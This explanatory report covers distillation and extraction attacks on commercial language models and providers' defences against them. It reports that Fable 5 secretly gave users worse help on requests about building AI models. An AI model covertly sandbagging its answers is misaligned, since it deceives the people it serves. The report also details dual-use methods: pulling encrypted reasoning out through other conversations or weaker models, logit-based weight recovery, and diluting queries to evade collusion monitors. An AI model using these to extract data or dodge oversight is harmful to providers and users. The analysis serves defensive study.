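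The later cases vary widely. The table uses figures from Anthropic's September report and OpenAI's statement.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI), extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 282 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
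| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 days | 2 |

A limit on each account might have slowed Alibaba and Zhipu, but it would not have affected the other three, whose accounts were less active than those of many ordinary users.

Closing accounts sooner makes a campaign more expensive because it needs more accounts. At 100 exchanges per account, 16 million exchanges would take 160,000 accounts. Recognising an account early therefore helps the provider, but the account's own history contains little evidence after so few exchanges.

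### Detectors that examine one account

PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measures the distance between each new query and the nearest earlier query from the same account that the model put in the same class. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. A program that generates inputs to explore the model tends to produce a different distribution, and PRADA raises an alarm when the distances fit a bell curve too poorly.

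SEAT (Zhang et al., 2021) turns each query into an embedding and counts the pairs of queries from one account whose embeddings are unusually close together. An account with too many such pairs is suspicious. The method resembles stateful detection of attacks on image classifiers.

Both methods need a fairly long series of queries from one account, which an account sending two a day does not provide. They also suit attacks on classifiers, in which a program makes many small variations on an input, whereas someone copying a language model can use thousands of different questions from an ordinary textbook.

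### Comparing windows of traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a whole window of queries with normal traffic. The window may contain queries from one account, a group of accounts or the entire service. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two collections of embeddings are.

The calculation uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that is close to 1 when two queries have similar embeddings and close to 0 when they have very different ones. For a normal collection X and a new window Y,

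MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

The first two averages measure how similar the queries are within each collection, and the third measures how similar they are between the two collections. If X and Y come from the same kind of traffic, the terms nearly cancel and the result is close to zero.

Suppose that half of a service's normal queries are about travel and half about cooking, and that the kernel is 1 for two queries on the same topic and 0.1 otherwise. The average kernel value between normal queries is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. In a window that contains only mathematics queries, the average is 1, and between that window and normal traffic it is 0.1. MMD² is then 0.55 + 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.35.

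If only a fifth of the window is mathematics and the rest is normal, the average similarity is 0.424 within the window and 0.46 between the two collections. MMD² falls to 0.55 + 0.424 − 0.92 = 0.054, which is 0.2² times the 1.35 for a window of only mathematics. In general, when attack queries make up a share ρ of a window and the rest is normal, MMD² is ρ² times its value for a window of only attack queries. At a 5% share, it is one four-hundredth of that value, and random variation between normal windows can easily hide it.

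Liu and colleagues set their alarm threshold without using attack examples. They compared 1,000 pairs of normal samples and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. They scored each new window of 1,500 queries by its average MMD² against 20 normal samples. The test covered 14 combinations of attack and normal queries. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries included film reviews, news articles and real chatbot conversations.

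| Share of attack queries in the window | MMD | SEAT, adapted | PRADA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (false positives) | 0.3% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 64.5% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 93.2% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

Liu and colleagues adapted SEAT and PRADA to windows of text embeddings, so the figures for these versions are weak evidence of how well the original methods perform on the attacks they were designed for. With MMD, a service with 10 million requests a day would fill about 6,700 windows and get only about 20 false alarms. However, each alarm would apply to 1,500 queries without identifying the accounts responsible, and an attacker would have to send 500,000 requests a day to reach even the 5% share of the whole service's traffic.

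The test conditions were also favourable, because Liu and colleagues took the normal queries for calibration and testing from the same collections, so normal traffic did not change between the two. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran an MMD test on successive weeks of real chatbot traffic. The test was supposed to raise a false alarm in 1% of weeks but did so in 11.6%.

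### Looking for accounts that move together

Khilar, an independent researcher, examined the hardest version of the problem, in which an attacker has hidden every payment, device and network address link between accounts, so the provider can use only the text of the queries. Each week, the provider must decide whether a group of accounts is working together and identify some of its members, while raising false alarms in no more than 1% of weeks.

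The data came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations in which a disguised network address stands in for each account. Khilar developed the detectors on about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then fixed the design and tested it once on 17 later weeks. In each simulated campaign, 50 colluding accounts replaced ordinary ones. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, with no account more active than a typical user.

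The monitor turns each account's queries into a numerical summary of their topics and compares it with traffic from the previous four weeks to find the direction in which the account departs from normal use. It then looks for a group of accounts that depart in the same direction, scores how concentrated the group's queries are, and compares that score with the highest scores of earlier weeks.

The most successful version, called hollowed selection, uses only the direction in which each account departs from normal, not how far. An attacker who mixes in harmless queries makes each account's departure smaller, but the accounts still depart in the same direction as one another. The table gives the results for hollowed selection in the final test.

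| Traffic | Weeks in which hollowed selection raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| No campaign | 0.3–1.9% |
| Mathematics problems from a published training set | 100% |
| The same, with half the queries replaced by ordinary ones | 50–96% |
| Real user prompts, with more mathematics than usual | 3–4% |
| Innocent benchmark test from ten accounts | 100% |

The ranges reflect different embedding models, random choices and numbers of accounts in the traffic. In the development weeks, detectors that examined accounts separately caught at most 1% of campaigns. These results are good evidence that comparing accounts helps a provider, even without payment or network data. But 17 weeks are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% precisely, and WildChat users may behave differently from businesses that use an API.

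### What limits every monitor of this kind

Ordinary users also act together. Hundreds of students ask about the same problem before a homework deadline, and a company's software sends the same template from several accounts. The alarm threshold has to be above the level reached by the most distinctive innocent group, or the provider will keep accusing its customers. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier. A provider can measure it on its own traffic without having seen an attack.

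In the worst case, a campaign's queries are statistically identical to those of an innocent group. If such a group appears in a share π of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, no test can catch the campaign in more than α/π of the weeks when it runs. With α = 1% and π = 20%, the limit is 5%.

If there is some difference, however small, the provider can wait for more evidence. Khilar applies a classical result from statistics, by which the best test that accumulates evidence needs on average about

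ln(1/α) ÷ D weeks,

where D measures how much the weekly scores with a campaign differ from those without one. At α = 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.6. With D = 0.5 the wait is about nine weeks, and if the attacker halves D, it doubles to 18. A patient provider would therefore catch such an attacker eventually, although the attacker keeps everything collected in the meantime.

Khilar also calculates how many useful queries an attacker can send without being noticed. In WildChat, 1.48% of ordinary queries were in the area of mathematics that the simulated attacker wanted. Over n queries, an attacker who imitates normal traffic gets this share, p, for free and can add only about

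√(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

more. Over twelve weeks, the 50 accounts would send 19,680 queries. About 291 of these could be useful because ordinary users ask as much, and the formula allows 51 more. Four times as many queries would only double the addition. The calculation assumes, however, that the provider already knows which accounts to watch, and an attacker whose accounts are unknown has more room.

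The monitor also needs a trustworthy record of normal traffic. If a campaign grows slowly during the weeks used to set the threshold, the monitor treats it as normal. In Khilar's test, this cut the detection rate of hollowed selection from 98% to 32%, and the rates of other detectors fell to almost nothing. Khilar advises keeping frozen copies of older records and checking whether the threshold drifts.

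### How large a share the colluders must have

In the final test, colluders made up at least a tenth of the accounts, since the largest weekly population was 469. Khilar also tried larger populations in which colluders made up 0.4% to 2.5% of accounts, but no detector worked there with an acceptable number of false alarms. The results do not cover shares between 2.5% and about 10%, so they do not establish the exact minimum share needed for detection.

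Real services are well below this range. Fifty colluding accounts out of 100,000 are 0.05%. Even 24,000 fraudulent accounts would be only 2.4% of a service with a million active users, and large providers have many more users. A provider therefore cannot currently rely on queries alone to discover a campaign in its total traffic.

In the larger populations, the detector failed because it no longer found the right accounts to score, although the true group of colluders still scored above the alarm threshold. Giving it some of the colluding accounts to start from may therefore help. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method recovered 96–100% of the full set. That test used a known campaign size and thresholds set with hindsight, so the result is probably optimistic. The approach still suits investigations, which tend to begin with a few accounts that share a payment card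 or a network address. Investigators could then use the text of the queries to find the others.

The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* describes a similar expansion, from the 4,000 users with a clear extraction pattern to a cluster of more than 15,000 with related prompts. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators made related accounts easier to find by adding the same fixed instruction to every request. Attackers who need uniformly formatted answers for training may find some such repetition hard to avoid.

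### What evasion costs the copier

An attacker who escapes detection may still learn very little. Khilar trained a small model with 360 million parameters on the answers from each simulated campaign and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model initially answered 3.5% of them correctly. Training on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from a mathematics data set raised its score by 10.4 points, but the detectors usually caught that campaign.

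Replacing half the queries with ordinary ones reduced the attacker's gain by 24% to 48%, depending on the number of queries, because the model learned nothing about mathematics from the ordinary ones. The best campaign that escaped every detector gained 4.4 points, or 42% of what the easily detected campaign gained. It gained less because too few questions were both useful and indistinguishable from those of real users.

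These drawbacks may not apply to a large AI company. A somewhat bigger model that could already do this kind of mathematics gained 9.8 points from 100 questions, and 800 more added nothing. It mainly had to learn how to present its answers, and it learned this equally well from ordinary-looking questions. The companies that American providers accuse of copying already have capable models, so for some skills they may need far fewer suspicious queries than Khilar's small model did. The experiment also used only one benchmark, two random starting points and ready-made answers, and the gains from the hidden campaigns were 4 to 18 problems out of 400.

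Early detection prevents only part of the damage. Khilar's monitor typically caught the simple mathematics campaign in its first week, but by then the small model had gained 8.8 points. Continuing to 10,000 queries would have raised the gain to 15.9 points, so closing the accounts after a week would have prevented less than half of it.

A company with its own customers can overcome the shortage of natural questions by forwarding its customers' questions, as Anthropic says Moonshot did. A monitor that sees only queries cannot distinguish a forwarding account from an ordinary one if both send the same mixture of requests. The forwarding account might still look unusual if it combined many people's conversations or passed on only the most valuable requests. Khilar did not simulate forwarding, which is a serious gap because documented campaigns already use it.

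### Classrooms, resellers and large firms

A monitor of this kind detects an unusual concentration of topics, whatever the purpose. In Khilar's final test, a harmless team that ran GSM8K from ten accounts set off hollowed selection every week, as often as the copying campaign did. With three accounts, the team set it off in 34% of weeks. Companies run such tests whenever they choose between models, so a provider that banned every flagged group would ban some of its most serious prospective customers.

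Metadata can mislead investigators too. Students in one classroom share a network address and often open their accounts on the same day. A large firm may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card and send the same instructions from all of them. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, heavy use relative to the subscription price, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. A start-up whose product has suddenly become popular would show the same signs.

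Resellers are the hardest case to judge, because suspicion of them is often partly correct. A reseller in a permitted country may be breaking the provider's terms even though most of its customers only want ordinary help, such as with homework. Anthropic reports that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Accounts that an investigator has proved are linked may therefore not share a single purpose or owner.

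Khilar proposes an experiment to obtain evidence that does not depend on past traffic. The provider slows service to a suspicious group of accounts during randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts take over the group's work. In simulations, this caught every campaign that shifted its work to other accounts, but it also flagged an innocent team with backup accounts in 82–98% of trials. The experiment takes twelve weeks, and any honest customer in the group gets slower service in the meantime.

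A person therefore has to review the evidence before the provider acts. When Khilar's monitor detected a group in the development weeks, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, although it flagged only 12–31% of those involved. This gives an investigator a good starting point for checking whether the customer has a product, asking for proof of identity, and finding out whether a school or a company is behind the accounts. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, but this would harm honest customers flagged by mistake, as would misleading answers from an image classifier.

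### Sharing signals among providers

The copiers use more than one provider. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Each company saw only part of the campaign. The joint advisory recommends that model providers, cloud platforms and the services that pass requests between them compare their findings, since the accused companies spread their traffic over all three.

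Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI gave its findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and to government channels. Khilar's result with partly known campaigns suggests why such sharing could work well. If one provider recognises a third of a proxy network by its payment cards, another may be able to find the rest in its own traffic, provided the network uses both providers.

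Sharing also spreads mistakes. A university that one company wrongly lists as a proxy network could lose access to several models on the same day, without learning who accused it or why. The companies that exchange lists also compete for customers, and the queries may be confidential. They can reduce these risks by sharing card fingerprints, network addresses and the wording of repeated templates instead of whole conversations, and by giving every entry an expiry date. A provider that receives a list should look for evidence in its own logs before it closes an account.

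## What can be read out through a model's answers, and how is that limited?

A provider that closes the accounts of someone copying its model cannot take back the answers it has already sent, but it can limit what each answer reveals. Besides the requested text, an answer may carry information about the model's weights, its reasoning, its training data or someone else's conversation. Some of these leaks are easy to close, but others come from features that honest customers use.

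### Recovering the last layer from scores

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it condenses all the text so far into a hidden state, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. Its last layer is a matrix W with one row of h weights for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by the hidden state to get that token's score, then converts the scores into probabilities. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is usually only a few thousand.

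Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an outsider can use the mismatch between a model's width and its larger vocabulary to work out the width and nearly all of the last layer. A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens has this mismatch.

| Token | Weights in W | Score, prompt 1 (hidden state 3, 1) | Score, prompt 2 (hidden state 1, 2) | Score, prompt 3 (hidden state 5, 0) |
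|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Friday | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| seat | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| refund | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

For "refund", the first prompt gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. An attacker who sees only the scores can notice that the scores for prompt 3 equal twice the scores for prompt 1, minus the scores for prompt 2. The scores for any later prompt will also be a weighted sum of the first two sets, because the hidden state has only two numbers. The attacker counts the independent sets and learns that the width is 2.

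The scores for the first two prompts also reveal the last layer, W, but only up to a linear map. They form a matrix Q = WG, where G contains the two hidden states. The attacker does not know G and cannot find it by sending more queries, because a model with last layer WG and hidden state G⁻¹g would produce exactly the same scores as one with last layer W and hidden state g.

Real services round their numbers, so a redundant set of scores is only approximately a mixture of the others. The researchers calculated singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. Their estimate was off by at most one for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

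No commercial service was known to return the score of every token. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to keep a model from using a certain word. An attacker could collect the scores a few at a time by raising different tokens into the visible few. To find a width of 2,048, the attacker needs just over 2,048 scores for each of just over 2,048 prompts. If each request reveals four new scores, that takes about a million requests, or about 12 days for one account making 60 requests a minute.

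Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and confirmed that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $200 and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the experiment in advance and checked that the method had worked.

A model's last layer is not enough to run a copy of the model. In a model the size of LLaMA 65B, with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that layer holds 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. But the layer reveals the model's width, which is a clue to its overall size, something providers often keep secret. Knowing one layer might also help with a later attack on the others.

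After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make it harder. A provider can, for example, report the probabilities from before the customer's adjustment, so that raising a token no longer exposes its score. This has very little effect on honest customers, because few need both features in the same request. Withholding the probabilities altogether affects them more and is not a complete fix, because the researchers also designed a version of the attack for services that accept adjustments but return no probabilities.

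### Why copiers want the reasoning

Companies that copy language models mostly want text to train on. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats copying a model's reasoning as one of the most urgent forms of the practice. If a teacher model solves a difficult equation and answers only "7", a student model trained on that answer learns very little about how to solve the next equation. The reasoning shows which method the teacher tried, where it found a mistake and how it checked the result, and the student can learn from every step.

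OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) describes an internal study that measured the difference between two student models. Both started from the same pretrained model and learned from a teacher model's work on programming and defensive security tasks. One student saw what a customer normally sees: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the exchanges with tools. The other saw the exact reasoning.

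OpenAI first trained both students to reproduce the teacher's text. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that students with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks at that stage. OpenAI then added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that, after this second stage, the student with the exact reasoning was ahead only with the largest computing budget tested. With smaller budgets, the student that had seen only summaries did better.

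OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive cyber capabilities. The study supports this most clearly for copiers who only imitate the model. The Chinese companies that American providers accuse of copying can also do reinforcement learning, so stolen reasoning may mainly save them time. The lead at the largest compute budget still matters, because someone attacking a valuable target would probably pay for as much computation as they could get.

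The result also means that hiding the reasoning still leaves copiers with plenty of useful material. A copier can train another model to guess the missing reasoning from the answer and the summary. Researchers did this with the outputs of GPT-5 mini. A small open model trained on the guessed reasoning scored 77.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 56.8% when trained on the answers and summaries alone.

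### Tying the reasoning to one conversation

A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. As Tom's Hardware explains, OpenAI's service encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. OpenAI then does not have to store it. Anthropic does much the same with its "thinking blocks".

The service decrypts the reasoning whenever it comes back, so the model has it as ordinary text and an attacker can get the model to write it out without breaking the encryption. Copiers moved encrypted blocks from one conversation to another and asked for the contents there. Independent researchers showed in July that they could also give a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company and have that model write it out. This worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google until the companies responded to the researchers'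 report. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes another method, in which the attacker edits the conversation that comes before the block.

Anthropic and OpenAI now bind the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. One way to do this is to hash the standing instructions, the list of tools and all earlier messages, and seal the hash inside the encrypted block. When the block comes back, the service hashes the conversation again and compares the two hashes. If even one word has changed, the hashes differ and the service can refuse to decrypt the block.

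Anthropic's API returns an error if anything before the block has changed, unless the developer has set it to remove the block and continue. OpenAI's API discards the reasoning that followed the altered message, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. Both companies also prevent older models, which have weaker protections, from reading the reasoning of their newest ones.

On several of its latest models, Anthropic also restricts each reasoning block to the account that created it and other accounts in the same organisation. A copier whose account is banned therefore cannot continue saved conversations from a new account. The rule also protects honest customers, because reasoning can repeat private details from a conversation, and someone who finds a leaked transcript cannot use another account to extract them. OpenAI had to close a path that allowed such extraction from another user's encrypted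 reasoning.

Binding causes trouble for developers whose software legitimately edits conversations. An agent that works for hours may shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change its tools partway through, and the service cannot distinguish these edits from an attacker's. Anthropic offers test versions of features that shorten conversations and change tools without breaking the check. If developers let the API remove the blocks instead, they may pay for considerably more output, presumably because the model has to redo its reasoning.

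Anthropic introduced the rule in stages. On models such as Opus 5.5, it applies only to API accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because the company saw the most abuse from new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every API account, including those that reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

### Refusing and billing the attempts

Binding does not protect the reasoning behind the answer the model is currently writing, because the model needs that reasoning to produce the answer. OpenAI therefore trains its models to refuse requests for the reasoning but still explain their answers. Classifiers check the input for extraction attempts and the output for leaked reasoning. They also check what the model sends to tools, because an attacker could otherwise have the model write its reasoning into a file. When the service streams an answer word by word, it can hold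 back suspicious passages until it has checked them.

OpenAI tested these defences with automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. The table gives average success rates for six attacker models.

| What the attacker wants | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

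OpenAI tested its own system, using programs rather than skilled people as attackers. It compared a new model under new safeguards with an old model under old ones, so the figures do not show how much each change contributed. The larger fall for earlier reasoning makes sense because binding blocks that route however the request is worded.

Even a success rate of 0.9% would give an attacker 9,000 pieces of reasoning from a million attempts, if the attempts were independent and nobody intervened. The provider has to treat the 991,000 failed attempts as a warning and close the accounts used for them.

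KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers. When blocked requests are free, an attacker can try a thousand wordings and pay only for the one that works. If every blocked request is charged and 1% of attempts succeed, each success costs as much as 100 requests. The company also limits usage by persistent offenders and says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began.

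In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence of a drop of around 90 to 99% in the data that copiers harvested. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens and gives the filters' false-positive rate as less than 0.1%. The filters therefore still block some legitimate requests, and the senders might be charged for those requests.

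Anthropic's figure describes real traffic, unlike OpenAI's test, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If copiers have found a method its filters miss, the true reduction is smaller. Nobody outside either company has checked the results. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic does not know how long its defences will withstand new techniques.

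Even if the 90% figure is accurate, a campaign as large as the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would still yield about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic reported in February for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, judged in June that existing defences were insufficient. Most of the measures described here came later, but the volume that would remain is a reason not to dismiss that judgement.

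### What customers lose

Providers generally charge for reasoning tokens as output, so customers pay for text they are not allowed to read, and they cannot check its length against the bill. A developer whose assistant has issued a wrong refund gets only a machine-written summary of the model's reasoning, which may omit the step that went wrong. A hospital or bank may have to explain a decision to a regulator using only such a summary.

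Providers can point out that a model's reasoning is an unreliable record of how it reaches its answer, so even a customer who could read all of it would not have a dependable explanation. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. But an incomplete record is often enough to show a programmer looking for a fault that the model misread a date. A provider could reasonably give the full reasoning to customers whose identity it has checked and who accept limits on how they use it, much as it does with security capabilities.

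### Making answers expensive to collect

Some researchers have tried to make copying a model take more computation without hiding any of its output. In 2022 Dziedzic and colleagues proposed calibrated proof of work, in which the user's computer must solve a puzzle before it can read the answer. A typical puzzle is to find a number that produces a hash beginning with n zeros in binary. This takes 2ⁿ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The service can check the solution with a single calculation.

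The calibration makes the puzzle harder for queries that reveal more about the model. The researchers used tools from differential privacy to estimate how much each query reveals. Someone trying to copy the model with unusual inputs therefore gets harder puzzles than a customer who sends ordinary ones. In tests on image classifiers, the method increased the attacker's computing effort up to 100-fold and regular users' effort up to twofold.

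The method suits a service whose attackers have little money. If every puzzle took one second, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would take 185 days on one processor core but less than an hour on 5,000 cores, and a company that trains large models has far more. Someone copying the model by forwarding real customers' questions would also get easy puzzles, since those questions look ordinary.

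### Making answers worse to learn from

Antidistillation sampling changes the wording of the teacher's output so that it misleads a student. At each step a model usually has several acceptable next tokens. The service takes a small stand-in for the student and estimates, for each token, how much training on it would increase the student's errors. It calls this estimate Δ and chooses the next token with a probability proportional to

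p × exp(λΔ),

where p is the token's normal probability and λ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with Δ = 0 for the first and Δ = 1 for the second. With λ = 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09, and the model now chooses the second token 64% of the time. To estimate Δ, the service runs the stand-in twice for each token, once with its normal weights and once with weights nudged towards more errors. This is cheap if the stand-in is much smaller than the teacher.

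Simply making the teacher model's output more random is a poor defence against distillation. In one experiment, a teacher scored 72% on a broad knowledge test, and a student trained on its output reached up to 52%. More randomness lowered the teacher's accuracy by about four points and left the student almost as accurate as before. "Antidistillation Sampling" reports that its method harms the student more for the same loss in the teacher's accuracy.

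It is doubtful how much protection remains against a copier who adapts. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as a contest between a teacher that must stay useful and a student that gives more weight to the most valuable examples. They found that such a student recovers much more of the teacher's ability than tests with a passive student suggest. Designers of defences for image classifiers repeatedly made the same mistake of testing against attackers who did not adapt. *Protecting the Trace* adds that existing methods need either extensive retraining of the teacher or a stand-in for the student, and a provider does not know which student a copier will use.

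Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, let the teacher model finish its reasoning and then rewrite the text to make it less useful for training. This can leave the answer unchanged, so honest customers who only want the result lose nothing, but those who read the reasoning to learn from it get a worse explanation. All these methods are most relevant to providers that show full reasoning, because those that show only summaries have little text left to alter.

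Customers may also object if a provider secretly makes a model's output worse. In June 2026 users discovered that Anthropic's Fable 5 could detect requests about building advanced language models and give less effective help without telling them. Willison (2026), citing a report in *Wired*, describes the outcry and Anthropic's decision to make the restriction visible. The restriction was not meant to prevent copying, but customers have the same reason to distrust answers they suspect were degraded for that purpose. An open refusal at least lets them complain or use another model.

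### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark may help to prove copying, though it does not prevent it. In a common design, the service uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a green half and a red half at every step, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Readers do not notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens in a text and compare the number with the half expected by chance.

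A student trained on watermarked text picks up some of the preference for green tokens. If g of the T tokens in its output are green, the strength of the evidence is

z = (g − T/2) ÷ √(T/4).

If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green, z = 200 ÷ 50 = 4. A count at least this high would happen by chance about three times in 100,000. In 2024 Sander and colleagues detected watermarked training text with a chance of error below one in 100,000, even when it made up only 5% of the training data. Ma and colleagues watermarked rewritten reasoning and could detect the watermarks in student models.

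A weak preference has little effect on honest users but takes more text to detect. Copiers can also remove the watermark. Pan and colleagues showed in 2025 that targeted paraphrasing of the training text eliminated it, as did correcting for it when the trained student generated answers. The second method took little computation and preserved what the student had learned. Watermarks are therefore most likely to catch careless copiers. Like the traces of other models' reasoning in Kimi K3, they also do not show who collected the text.

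### Training text in the answers

Language models memorise some of their training text, especially passages that occur many times. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered, word for word, more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data. Their prompts made the model stop behaving like an assistant and produce raw text. Some of the passages contained people's contact details.

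A provider can block such prompts once it knows about them. The researchers warned that blocking them leaves the text in the weights, so another prompt may still extract it. A more general defence compares the output with the training data and stops the model before it reproduces a long passage. The comparison can use a Bloom filter, a compact table of hashes that can be used to check whether a passage is probably in the training data without storing the data itself.

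Ippolito and colleagues built such a filter in 2022. It prevented every exact copy, but the model could still output the same passages with small changes in spelling, spacing or style. An exact-match filter therefore offers weak protection for a medical record, since a slightly altered copy still reveals the diagnosis. It also hinders customers who want an accurate quotation from a law or a poem.

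Providers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate text before training. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about ten times less often, with no loss of quality. Secrets are harder to remove than duplicates, however, and a provider that finds a leak after release may have to retrain the model or rely on filters.

### Was this record in the training data?

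In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Confidence scores can reveal this, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in 2021 that withholding them is not enough to protect a classifier. They altered inputs slightly and found that the labels of training-set members tended to withstand larger changes. This attack worked about as well as those that use scores.

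Large language models seem to be less exposed, because they train on so much text that most passages leave little trace. In 2024 Duan and colleagues tested several attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most did barely better than guessing. In 2025 Hayes and colleagues succeeded with a stronger attack that required training many comparison models, but its accuracy remained modest in realistic conditions. These results are averages over many documents, and a rare or often repeated record may be much easier to identify. Patient records may also be much easier to identify if a hospital has trained a model on only a few thousand patients.

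Differential privacy gives a guarantee for every record. During training, the developer limits how far any one example can change the weights and adds random noise. If an attack wrongly accuses a share F of non-members, it can correctly identify at most

e^ε × F + δ

of the members, where ε and δ measure the strength of the guarantee and smaller values are better. Google released a language model called VaultGemma in September 2025 with ε = 2 and a negligible δ. An attack that wrongly accuses 1% of non-members can then identify at most 7.4% of members.

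That guarantee applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so somebody whose details appear in many documents has less protection. It also reduces performance. Google said that VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Few providers of general assistants would accept that loss, but it may be acceptable for a small model with a narrow medical task.

### Reading other customers' prompts from the clock

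Many requests to a language model begin with the same text, such as an airline's standing instructions. Services save the calculations for that opening in a cache and reuse them, which reduces the cost and lets the answer start sooner. If all customers share one cache, an attacker can submit a guessed opening and tell from the delay before the first word whether somebody has recently sent the same text.

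In 2025, Gu and colleagues tested for shared prompt caches by comparing response times for prompts that should and should not have been in the cache. They found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared a cache between users. An attacker has to guess the opening of another user's prompt correctly to detect it, so the leak is most serious when there are few possible openings, as with a standard form that starts with a patient's name.

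Providers can fix this by giving each organisation its own cache, and several changed their systems or documentation after Gu and colleagues reported the problem. Customers keep most of the benefit of caching because they mostly reuse their own instructions. However, the end users of a single product may still share a cache. All the airline's passengers reach the model through the same account, so one passenger might use response times to test whether another had sent a particular prompt. The airline can prevent this by putting its standing instructions first and excluding everything personal from the cache.

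### Topics in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the content of a message from anyone watching the network, such as an internet provider or somebody on the same wireless network, but it doesn't hide the size or timing of each packet. Chat services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so the sizes and intervals form a pattern that depends on the words.

Microsoft researchers described an attack that exploits this pattern, called Whisper Leak, in November 2025. They asked 28 language models questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed with thousands of unrelated ones, and trained a classifier on the encrypted traffic alone. For many of the models, the classifier distinguished these questions from the rest almost perfectly. The researchers estimated that, even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, an observer could set a threshold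 for many models at which every flagged conversation was on the topic and still catch at least 5% of the conversations about it. A government could do a lot of harm by using such a classifier to find people who discuss a banned subject.

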